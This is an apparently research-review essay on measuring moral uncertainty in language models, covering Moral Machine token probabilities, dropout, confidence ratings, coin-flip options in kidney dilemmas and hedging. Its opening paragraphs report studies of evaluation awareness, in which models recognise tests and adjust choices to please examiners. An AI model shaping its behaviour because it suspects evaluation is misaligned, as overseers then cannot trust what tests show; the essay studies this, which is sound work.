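*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a behavioural audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The audit found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how far, or in which direction, suspecting a test changes what the model does, which a survey researcher would need to know.

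Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't settle whether it suspected a test earlier. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers gave models scenarios about covering up fraud and violent crime, and asked four of them, ten times each, whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently answered that it was an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 mostly refused to engage. But in the transcripts, models treated the question itself as a sign of a test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had suspected one in the main experiment.

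None of these measurements used MoralChoice. A two-sentence dilemma might be harder to recognise as a test than an elaborate scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, or it might be easier, because few real users would ask for advice about a dying parent and insist on a one-letter reply. A model that recognised the format might consistently give the answer it predicted an examiner would approve of. That would lower QF-E and raise QF-C, making the model look as if it had a fixed opinion. The move towards decisive rule-following in newer models fits this explanation, but it also fits stronger preference training and familiarity with the dataset. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by placing the same dilemmas inside ordinary requests for advice and checking whether the answers become more divided.

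## Token probabilities on Moral Machine dilemmas

The MoralChoice survey had to use a few dozen sampled answers to estimate how often each model chose each option. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, did this with 32 open models and thousands of dilemmas about self-driving cars. They then randomly disturbed the models' computations, found that most models' choices moved closer to those of the average person, and attributed this to greater uncertainty. The probabilities are precise, but there is little evidence that they measure moral uncertainty, and the disturbance may have done something other than increase uncertainty.

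### The dilemmas and the one-token answer

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports that the experiment collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries. It varied nine factors: the potential victims' age, gender, fitness, social status, species and number, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated an effect averaged over all the others, such as how much more often people spared the young than the old. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

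Kwon and colleagues generated 1,000 dilemmas for each factor, such as age, varying one factor at a time. In one age dilemma, the car can continue ahead and kill three children and two women (Case 1), or swerve and kill five elderly people (Case 2). They asked the model which case is "better for autonomous driving" and required a one-word answer. They started the model's reply with the word "Case", read the logits of "1" and "2" as the next token, and converted them into probabilities that add up to 1. They measured confidence as the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is 0 for an even split, 0.04 for 60/40 and 0.64 for 90/10.

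Reading token probabilities from the logits takes one pass and has no sampling error. Repeated sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the same kind of probability, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) points out, but telling 99% from 99.9% takes hundreds of answers. Reading the logits requires access to them, which *MORABLES* (2025) reports was unavailable for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models it tested.

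The cost is that the model cannot decline, qualify its answer, ask a question or reason first. Kwon and colleagues checked that "1" and "2" together received 98.4% of the probability after "Case", so the models had no trouble with the format. But the check doesn't tell us whether a model would have started its reply with "Case" at all. For a model left to itself,

$$P(\text{"Case 1"}) = P(\text{"Case"}) \times P(\text{"1"} \mid \text{"Case"})$$

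and the method measures only the last factor. Suppose a model would begin with "Case" 20% of the time and otherwise object to ranking lives. If it then prefers "1" nine times out of ten, the method records 90%, although the model would answer "Case 1" only 18% of the time.

### Confidence that depends mostly on the model

In the paper's main observational finding, confidence varied more between models than between moral factors. Most Gemma models were highly confident whatever the dilemma was about, while Llama models tended to show weak preferences throughout. A few models, such as the very small Qwen3-0.6B, varied a lot between factors. People's preferences vary much more from one factor to the next than those of most models. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are close to evenly split on whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident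 on both.

Moral Machine dilemmas are not equally hard. In one published example, either one woman dies or a woman, a girl and a man do. In another, two female athletes die either way, and the only question is whether the car should swerve. Token confidence that is similar across dilemmas but differs between models is therefore not much use as a measure of moral certainty.

This argument has limits. Uniformly high confidence is compatible with settled moral views, since a model could be equally sure that more lives should be saved and that cars shouldn't swerve. Uniformly low confidence is harder to interpret as moral doubt, because the model would also have to doubt whether to spare people rather than pets. The Llama family, whose token preferences are generally weak, also includes the two models whose written choices were closest to people's.

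The human comparison is also less informative than it looks, because the public can split evenly over swerving even if no individual is unsure.

Averaging over 1,000 dilemmas can hide differences within a factor. The published distributions do vary within factors, and some have two peaks. A better test, which Kwon and colleagues don't report, would be whether a model is less confident when choosing between three deaths and four than when choosing between one and five.

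Models could differ in overall confidence without differing in moral doubt if some convert a slight leaning into a firm answer and others don't. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found large differences of this kind among ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study first estimated each model's stance on up to 20 dilemmas by asking how acceptable each course of action was, using several scales and wordings. It then fitted the forced choices to

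$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the stance, from −1 to 1, $m$ is the push from the form of the question, and $s$ determines how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. With a mild stance of 0.2 and no push from the form, a model with $s = 0.05$ chooses the favoured option 98% of the time and a model with $s = 0.5$ chooses it 60% of the time. Every model ran at temperature 1, yet the fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Huang tested different models from Kwon's team, so this is a plausible explanation of their result and no more than that.

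Some of the confidence may also come from an option's position or label. The order model would get the highest possible confidence score. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that biases in how researchers presented the options had confounded earlier work of this kind, and that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. Outside ethics, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes tests on American Community Survey questions in which many models' answers moved towards an even spread once the order was randomised. Kwon and colleagues do not report comparing each dilemma in both orders.

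### Three entropies and two kinds of mutual information

The paper also divides uncertainty into three quantities. In the notation used here, $p(x)$ is the probability of "1" on dilemma $x$, $H$ is the two-option entropy, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all dilemmas in a set.

$$\text{Total entropy} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]\big)$$

$$\text{Conditional entropy} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(x))\big]$$

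$$\text{Mutual information} = \text{total entropy} - \text{conditional entropy}$$

Total entropy averages the probabilities first and then measures how spread out the average is. Conditional entropy measures the spread on each dilemma and then averages. Three extreme models show the difference (all values are in bits):

| Model | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
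| Always answers "Case 1" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 on every dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain on every dilemma, "1" on half and "2" on half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that always spares the larger group with complete certainty belongs in the third row if that group appears equally often in each lane, and its total entropy is then at its maximum. If the test had always put the larger group in the same lane, the same model would have scored zero on all three measures. Total entropy therefore depends partly on how the designers assigned groups to lanes. Conditional entropy is the only measure that averages how evenly the model splits its probability between the options in each dilemma, so it is the only one that could plausibly reflect doubt about individual dilemmas.

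Mutual information is the average distance between a model's answer distribution on each dilemma and its overall distribution. Scherrer and colleagues' decomposition uses the same algebra, but they averaged over different forms of a single dilemma, where any dependence on the form is a defect. Here the average is over different dilemmas, and a sensible model's answers should depend on who is in each lane. Mutual information doesn't show what the answers depend on, however, because a model that always chose the case with the longer description could also score 1 bit.

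Kwon and colleagues correctly describe their mutual information as the dependence of the output on the input. They also treat it as a component of uncertainty, though, which invites confusion with a Bayesian quantity of the same name. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the Bayesian version to decide which examples were most worth labelling. It keeps the input $x$ fixed and averages over plausible settings of the model's parameters, $\theta$ (here no longer a stance):

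$$I(y;\theta \mid x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]$$

Bayesian mutual information is high when different versions of the model are each confident but disagree. In the aunt's dilemma, if 60% of the plausible versions are certain she should tell and the rest are certain she should keep the promise, the mutual information is 0.97 bits. If every version is split 60/40, it is zero, although the overall answer distribution is the same.

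For language models, *Distilling What Matters* (2026) approximates this quantity by running the same text through a model several times with parts randomly switched off, and treating each run as a different plausible model. Kwon and colleagues mention the Bayesian quantity in their literature review and switch off parts of their models in a similar way, but their formulas average over dilemmas. Their mutual information can therefore be high even for a single version of the model with no uncertainty. The Bayesian version is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it measures divergence rather than ignorance.

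### What dropout changed

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a model. Developers often use it during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on particular connections, and normally turn it off afterwards. Kwon and colleagues left it on while the models answered, setting a random 5% or 10% of the attention weights to zero. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one.

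Total entropy and mutual information rose significantly, while conditional entropy hardly changed. To see how the models' choices changed, the researchers had them write out answers to a separate set of 10,000 dilemmas that varied several factors at once. From these answers, they calculated nine average effects for each model and measured their Euclidean distance from the human effects. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human effects, seven moved farther away and one stayed at the same distance.

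| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance with 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.312 | 1.289 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.291 |

Qwen3-1.7B improved most. Three annotators also judged 100 of its dilemmas without knowing which version gave which answers, and their choices were closer to those of the version with dropout. The paper concludes that reducing overconfidence can make models' decisions more consistent with human moral intuitions.

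The entropy results don't support this interpretation. If dropout had made the models more doubtful about individual dilemmas, their probabilities should have moved towards 50/50 and conditional entropy should have risen. A simple model with a position bias shows another way the reported pattern could arise. Suppose the content of the dilemma shifts the logit gap by 2 towards "1" in half the cases and by 2 towards "2" in the other half, while position bias always adds 2 towards "1". We can then either remove the position bias or make the answers less decisive by halving every logit gap.

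| Version | Probability of "1" in each half | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% and 50% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Position bias removed | 88% and 12% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| All gaps halved | 88% and 50% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Kwon and colleagues found that total entropy and mutual information rose while conditional entropy stayed almost unchanged. Removing the position bias produces this pattern and leaves the model's moral leanings exactly as strong as before. Making every answer less decisive instead raises conditional entropy and lowers mutual information.

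Weaker position bias could also explain why models moved closer to people. Answers chosen for their position don't depend on who is in which lane, so they pull all nine effects towards zero. With less position bias, a model that broadly shares people's preferences would show them more clearly. The paper reports that models whose mutual information rose more tended to improve more, while changes in total and conditional entropy were not significantly related to improvement. This fits the position-bias explanation better than an explanation based on doubt.

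Random noise could also have improved some models' agreement with people by weakening preferences that were stronger than people's. If people's average effect for a factor is 0.2 and a model's is 0.9, making a third of the model's answers random lowers its effect to 0.6, which is closer to people's. The same noise can reduce agreement where people's preferences are strong. In the paper's detailed example, Llama-3.1-70B, dropout reduced agreement on age and species, two of the three factors on which people's preferences are strongest.

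Without dropout, Qwen3-8B tended to save fewer people rather than more, and with dropout it shifted towards saving more. Neither weaker position bias nor added noise fully explains this shift, because they can strengthen or dilute a preference but can't reverse it. One untested possibility is that the model had sometimes been choosing whom to save when the question in effect asked whom to kill, and that dropout disrupted this mistake.

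The rise in mutual information is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of dropout passes per dilemma. If there was only one, each dilemma got a different random disturbance, and the formula would count the resulting variation as dependence on the dilemma. Averaging many passes on each dilemma would remove most of this error. Asking every dilemma in both orders would test the position-bias explanation. Raising the sampling temperature without dropout would show how much of the improvement comes from randomness alone.

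However, dropout seems to do more than add noise, creating an internal state that partly resembles ordinary factual uncertainty. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used dropout to make models less reliable on easy science and common-sense questions, then trained linear probes on the disturbed activations to predict whether an answer would be correct. When they applied these probes to the undisturbed models on much harder questions, the probes estimated the models' chances of being right notably better than probes trained without artificial uncertainty. They found this in versions of three models that Kwon's team also tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4).

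This makes induced moral uncertainty more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the probes learned to predict factual mistakes and Kwon's team examined only outputs. Someone could apply such a probe to the Moral Machine dilemmas with and without dropout. A clear difference would show that dropout creates a state like factual uncertainty on these dilemmas too, but showing that the uncertainty concerned the moral question would take a further experiment.

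### First tokens and written answers

All of this assumes that first-token probabilities are related to what the model would say if it could reply freely. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers had little choice but to rank the probabilities of the options for base models such as GPT-3, whose written replies were hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models can write a usable answer, and it often differs from the one the first-token probabilities indicate. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented what such models wrote and were more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers were. It also warned that the scores were especially unreliable on topics where models were likely to refuse.

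Researchers have since fixed part of this problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways first-token readings fail. The model may start with other words, such as "I believe the answer is A", so its first token isn't one of the options. Or it may produce a valid label that means something else, as when "A" is the first word of a sentence. The paper's remedy is to write the beginning of the reply for the model, as Kwon and colleagues did with "Case". A "1" after "Case" is unlikely to mean anything but the first option, so the 2024 results don't transfer directly to their experiment.

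Starting the reply for the model doesn't solve the problem of reasoning. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring an answer immediately and letting a model reason first measure the probabilities of different events. If $r$ is a possible chain of reasoning, the two are

$$P(\text{"1"} \mid \text{prompt}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{"1"} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

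and nothing requires them to be equal. A model could be split 60/40 when it has to answer at once and choose the same option every time after thinking. Reasoning does seem to matter on these dilemmas. Across 75 model configurations, Takemoto found that models with extended reasoning were closer to human preferences than others of similar size, especially among smaller models.

Moral verdicts can also change with how researchers ask for them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It varied where the instructions appeared, the order in which the model gave the parts of its answer, and whether the model had to choose from fixed options. Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three protocols. The changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and models that were less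 consistent on a dilemma when asked repeatedly were also more likely to change their verdict when the presentation changed. Near-ties between verdicts would explain both this pattern and the effect of irrelevant stories on MoralChoice answers.

The most encouraging results for forced choice come from Huang, who also let models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers never assigned opposite verdicts in the 22,471 cases where both found a clear decision. The written decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings and the same with the forced choices. But the forced choices in that comparison were averages over many matched versions of each question, chosen so that the effects of wording and position cancelled out. Those effects could still distort a single reading after "Case".

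The models in Huang's study could say that they were undecided, but they almost never did. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, even though the dilemmas included assisted dying and killing one person to save others. The first-token method's ban on abstaining may therefore matter less than it seems to, at least for current frontier models. Researchers also can't measure how unsure these models are by counting how often they decline to choose.

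## Stated confidence and indecision in trolley and kidney cases

A forced choice does not let a model report its confidence. Researchers can ask for a confidence rating along with the verdict, or add an option to avoid choosing, such as a coin flip. Both seem closer to moral uncertainty than a split in repeated answers. But ratings and coin flips are also outputs, and linking them to an internal state requires evidence, just as it does for token probabilities.

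### Confidence ratings without a verdict

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 31 versions of the trolley problem. In every version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, which would kill one other person. Fifteen versions varied the means of diverting it, such as a lever, a bribe or a military order. The other sixteen kept the lever and varied who the people were, for example by making the one person a sibling or a convicted criminal. The paper analysed one response to each version, sampled at temperature 0.5.

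A response counted as a choice only if it clearly recommended an act. It counted as making no definite choice if it only set out the arguments, attributed the case for diverting to utilitarianism or to "most people", or left the decision to the reader's values. By this rule, 19 responses favoured diverting the trolley, one favoured doing nothing and 11 made no definite choice.

All 31 responses nevertheless included a confidence rating. The 15 responses to the mechanism versions all gave ratings of 8 or 9 out of 10, with a mean of 8.33, although 4 of them made no definite choice. The response to the ordinary lever version concluded that "the decision ultimately depends on one's moral and philosophical perspective" and gave a confidence of 8.

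The response recommended nothing, so that 8 can't be a credence that the recommended act is right. It might be confidence that the usual argument for pulling the lever is a good one, that the response describes the debate fairly, or that the question has no single answer. It might also be a number that often follows a careful answer in the training data. Factual studies can avoid much of this ambiguity by specifying what the confidence refers to. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, prompts the model with its earlier answer and has it rate how likely that answer is to be correct, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

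The trolley ratings are not arbitrary, though. Sorting the published ratings by whether the response made a choice gives a clear pattern:

| Confidence rating | Responses with a definite choice | Responses without one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |

Ratings were lower on average in the identity versions (7.81), but only because of the responses that made no choice. Responses that made a choice averaged 8.45 in the mechanism versions and 8.44 in the identity versions. So higher ratings seem to go with willingness to recommend something. This is weak evidence, since there is only one response per version and the researchers mark several codings as borderline. A model that has just written that there is no right answer may also pick a lower number simply because it fits the text so far.

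The wording of the responses is also hard to interpret. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures hedging by counting words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracting words such as "perhaps" and "seems", and dividing by the length of the text. Llama's sentence about the lever contains none of those words, even though it gives no verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests that models learn to sound morally mature in alignment training because raters reward it. "It depends on one's values" could be an example of this style, and some models hedge in their advice even though they hold a position.

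Dasdan and colleagues also examined activations using Transluce, which attaches automatically written descriptions to individual neurons. About 5% of the neurons listed for each prompt had descriptions related to ethics, and these ranked higher in the trolley versions than in a mixed set of other moral prompts. This result provides little evidence about uncertainty, because the researchers selected neurons by words such as "moral" and "dilemma" and did not look for uncertainty. They also took the neuron lists from a separate run of each prompt, so the data can't show whether the activations behind a rating of 6 differed from those behind a 9.

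### The option to flip a coin

A coin-flip option is easier to score than a confidence rating. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 pairs of patients from an earlier experiment with human participants. Both patients in a pair need the same donor kidney, and the one who doesn't get it is likely to die within a year. The profiles give each patient's age, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. In one version, people and models had to choose Patient A or Patient B, and in another they could also choose "Flip a coin". Each model judged each pair 60 times at temperature 1.

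Without the coin-flip option, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.3% of the answers from each model. Part of this difference arises because the human figure combines answers from many people, while each model is a single respondent. The coin-flip version is a fairer comparison because each person who takes the coin is declining to choose.

People used the coin across most of the pairs, but models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, though still much less than people did. The study's later training experiment allows a rough estimate of how often people flipped it. Four open models that never chose the coin predicted 54–58% of people's decisions when people had two options and 41–46% when people could also flip. If the models were as accurate on the decisions where people didn't flip as on the two-option decisions,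 people flipped in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to make the models less decisive:

- **Wording.** They replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Indecision stayed rare under all four, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.
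- **Chat history.** In the main experiment, models saw their own answers to the earlier pairs. Without this history, three models flipped slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped every time on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank.
- **Order.** Shuffling the pairs or swapping the two patients' positions had a negligible effect on how often models chose the coin.
- **Temperature.** At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but they also produced a great deal of gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision. Four other models never chose it at temperature 0 or 2.
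- **Training.** After fine-tuning on 3,960 human decisions, the four open models that had never flipped did so in a substantial share of cases.

The training result shows that the coin-flip rate is easy to change, but brief training on other people's answers seems unlikely to have made the models morally unsure. More than 60% of the tuned models' coin flips fell on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. This mismatch may be only weak evidence about the models, because the training examples described the patients but not the respondent, and people flipped at fairly similar rates across pairs. If people flip 22% of the time, a model that flips equally often but at random will place 78% of its flips on cases where the person chose and will miss 78% of the person's flips.

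### Why a model that never flips may still be unsure

Flipping a coin is rarely the best response to moral doubt. Suppose that a chooser has a credence of 0.6 in a view on which Patient A should get the kidney and 0.4 in a view on which Patient B should, and that the two views attach equal importance to the choice. If the chooser maximises expected choiceworthiness, the coin's value is the average of the values of choosing A and choosing B:

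$$\text{value of coin} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{value of A} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{value of B} \;\le\; \max(\text{value of A},\ \text{value of B})$$

The coin can at best tie with the better option, unless a lottery has some value of its own, such as fairness.

The kidney study also contains direct evidence that consistent answers can hide a near-tie. In a separate experiment with no coin, models compared patients who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Without chat history, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro decided each comparison the same way every time. But when a young patient who drank often competed with an old patient in the same health who drank rarely, both models chose whichever patient was labeled "Patient A", as the order model would. Age and drinking favored different patients in these cases, which suggests that the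 label was breaking a near-tie.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices were similarly fragile. Describing Patient B first changed which patient it preferred in 36% of the 14 original pairs. These changes occurred only where the patients differed in number of dependents, the attribute on which models agreed least.

Models may also avoid options like the coin for reasons unrelated to ethics. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier findings that models are bad at producing random outputs and do poorly on multiple-choice questions where "None of the above" is correct. A model that tends to avoid such options would seldom choose the coin, however unsure it was.

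Choosing to flip a coin doesn't establish doubt either. Gemini 1.5 Pro's unanimous choice of the coin flip is consistent with a firm view that drinking should not count against anyone and that a lottery is therefore fair. Of the alternative wordings, only "I need more information" describes uncertainty, and the missing information could be purely factual.

### What stated confidence predicts

Researchers can learn what a confidence rating measures by checking what it predicts. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this in two phases. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence in the answer, without knowing about the second phase. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would show the user "I don't know". The main tests used multiple-choice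 questions on facts and science, with four models that answered without reasoning first.

Kumaran compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen answer, after rescaling the token probabilities on a separate set of questions. The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For commitment, it compares answers the model later stood by with answers it withdrew. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table covers ratings on the ten-label scale:

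| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting correctness (range) | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Advantage for commitment over correctness (median) | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Predicting commitment after removing the overlap between the two measures (median) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Predicting correctness after removing the overlap (median) | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Models that reason before answering showed the same gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Token probabilities predicted correctness less well in those models, probably because the models' uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning.

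The gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its estimate fell below 50%, its confidence ratings would predict abstention perfectly, however bad the estimates were. The last two rows of the table are meant to rule this out. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability, the remainder still predicted commitment but not correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit.

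This test is less decisive than it looks. If the model uses the same noisy estimate to rate its confidence and to decide whether to abstain, the noise will affect both, and the remainder will predict commitment without predicting correctness even if the model has no separate readiness to commit. But in several cases the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which noise doesn't easily explain, so Kumaran's interpretation may still be correct.

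Immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before it saw the question about committing, a linear probe on its activations predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes read almost perpendicular directions in the activations. A decision probe applied just before the model answered reached 0.68, so most of the signal appeared with the answer.

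Kumaran then built a steering direction from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing the activations towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. This is good evidence that something related to stated confidence affects the model's behaviour, which is the kind of evidence needed to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion. Weak tracking of correctness does not disqualify stated confidence as a form of belief. As Kumaran notes, a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still be a confidence signal, and stated probabilities may be good measures of belief in other tasks.

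All of these questions had known answers, but moral dilemmas don't, so half of Kumaran's comparison can't be made for the trolley and kidney cases. The main reason to trust token probabilities in the factual experiments is that they tracked correctness, and there is no such evidence for disputed moral questions.

The other half of the comparison would still work. Researchers could ask the model for a verdict on the aunt's dilemma and a confidence rating, then let it decide whether to show the verdict to a user. The link between trolley ratings and definite choices suggests that stated confidence would predict this decision too. But a model might withhold a moral verdict because its developer trained it not to take sides, so an internal state that predicted withholding could be caution about giving the verdict rather than doubt about whether it is right.

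### Matching hedges to answers

Even if a model cannot report a moral credence, it might be able to report how its own answers would vary. *SelfReflect* (2025), a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tests this by asking for a summary of the answers a model might give and comparing it with a sample of the model's actual answers. Let $A^{(1:N)}$ be $N$ sampled answers, $S$ the summary and $B$ one further answer. The summary is ideal if

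$$I(A^{(1:N)};B) = I(S;B)$$

where $I$ is the information that one thing carries about another. In other words, reading the summary should be as useful for predicting the next answer as reading all the samples.

To measure how far a summary falls short, the researchers hide one word $b_i$ of a further answer and have a language model guess it twice. It sees the question $q$ and the rest of the answer $b_{-i}$ both times, with the summary $s$ the first time and the samples the second. The score is the distance $W$ between the two sets of guesses:

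$$m(s) = W\big(p(b_i \mid q, s, b_{-i}),\; p(b_i \mid q, a^{(1:N)}, b_{-i})\big)$$

For example, suppose a model's answers on the aunt's dilemma split 60/40 between telling the truth and hiding it, and the further answer reads "She should ___ the truth". Guesses for the blank based on the samples should be about 60% "tell" and 40% "hide". Guesses based only on the summary "She should tell the truth" might be 95% "tell" and 5% "hide". If the two words count as one unit apart, the distance between these two sets of guesses is 0.35. A summary that mentioned the minority answer and its approximate share would bring the distance close to zero.

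By this standard, models describe their own answer distributions poorly. A model's description of how divided it is therefore can't replace sampling its answers, let alone show what it represents internally.

Training can narrow part of this gap. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduce Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. For each factual question, they sample ten answers from a model and calculate how often the others agree with each one. They then add a hedge that matches the agreement rate, such as "likely" for 60% or "certain" for 95%, and train the model on the hedged answers.

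The score is based on the average difference between how decisive an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. Before training, three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59. Training with the hedges written into the sentence raised the scores to 0.71–0.79. OLMo 2 13B did nearly as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77), and its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

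The trained model hedges in a single response, without first sampling ten answers, so its activations must contain some information about how its answers would vary. This is evidence against the complaint that hedges are only stylistic. The result is also consistent with *SelfReflect*, since choosing a suitable hedge for one answer is easier than describing all the alternatives.

But Eikema and colleagues treat the answer distribution as the model's beliefs, which is the step in dispute for moral questions. Suppose the training worked perfectly on four imagined models, each facing the aunt's dilemma with "tell her" listed first:

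| Imagined model | How often it answers "tell her" | Hedge on "tell her" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.6, answers in proportion | 60% | "likely" |
| Imitates a public split 60/40 | 60% | "likely" |
| Credence 0.6, always gives the likelier answer | 100% | "certain" |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | "certain" |

All four would get a perfect score, although the first and third have the same credence and the other two have none.

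## Whether choices across many tasks fit one degree of belief

The four imagined models from the last section are hard to tell apart because the tester keeps asking them the same question. People's degrees of belief affect many kinds of decisions. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely will tend to say so, take an umbrella, move the picnic indoors and turn down an even-odds bet that the afternoon will be dry. If a language model's reports and decisions all fit a single probability in this way, and that probability also predicted its answers to a new kind of question, that would be much better evidence of a credence than a split in repeated answers. Researchers now have fairly strong evidence of this kind for factual questions.

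### Two views of what a credence is

On a dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the right ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves just as a human would. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about what goes on in his head. On the opposing, representational view, a belief requires an internal representation with the right content, which the believer can use in reasoning and planning. Rudolfo's behaviour would then be good evidence of his beliefs but would not constitute them.

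A standard objection to the dispositional view is that people with the same belief can behave differently. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage deal with this by inferring credences and preferences together. If an agent's choices satisfy certain rationality conditions, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility with one set of credences.

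The two views can disagree about a language model, because it might encode a probability that doesn't affect its decisions, or make decisions that fit a probability it doesn't encode. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) therefore treats internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions.

### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Their semantic claim is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. These researchers can't mean only token probabilities, because they also attribute confidence in claims about the world. Many also want models to report their confidence honestly, which requires distinguishing real confidence from a good imitation of a well-calibrated speaker. Keeling and Street conclude that the researchers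 mean a mental state that helps cause behaviour, as credences do in humans, rather than a summary of choices.

Their metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive. Models learn to reproduce human language, so their reports of confidence are weak evidence that they have such beliefs. Linear probes can often tell true statements from false ones, but if a model had desires that were stronger for true statements, a probe could be detecting those desires instead of beliefs. A model could also represent statements as true or false without representing degrees of confidence.

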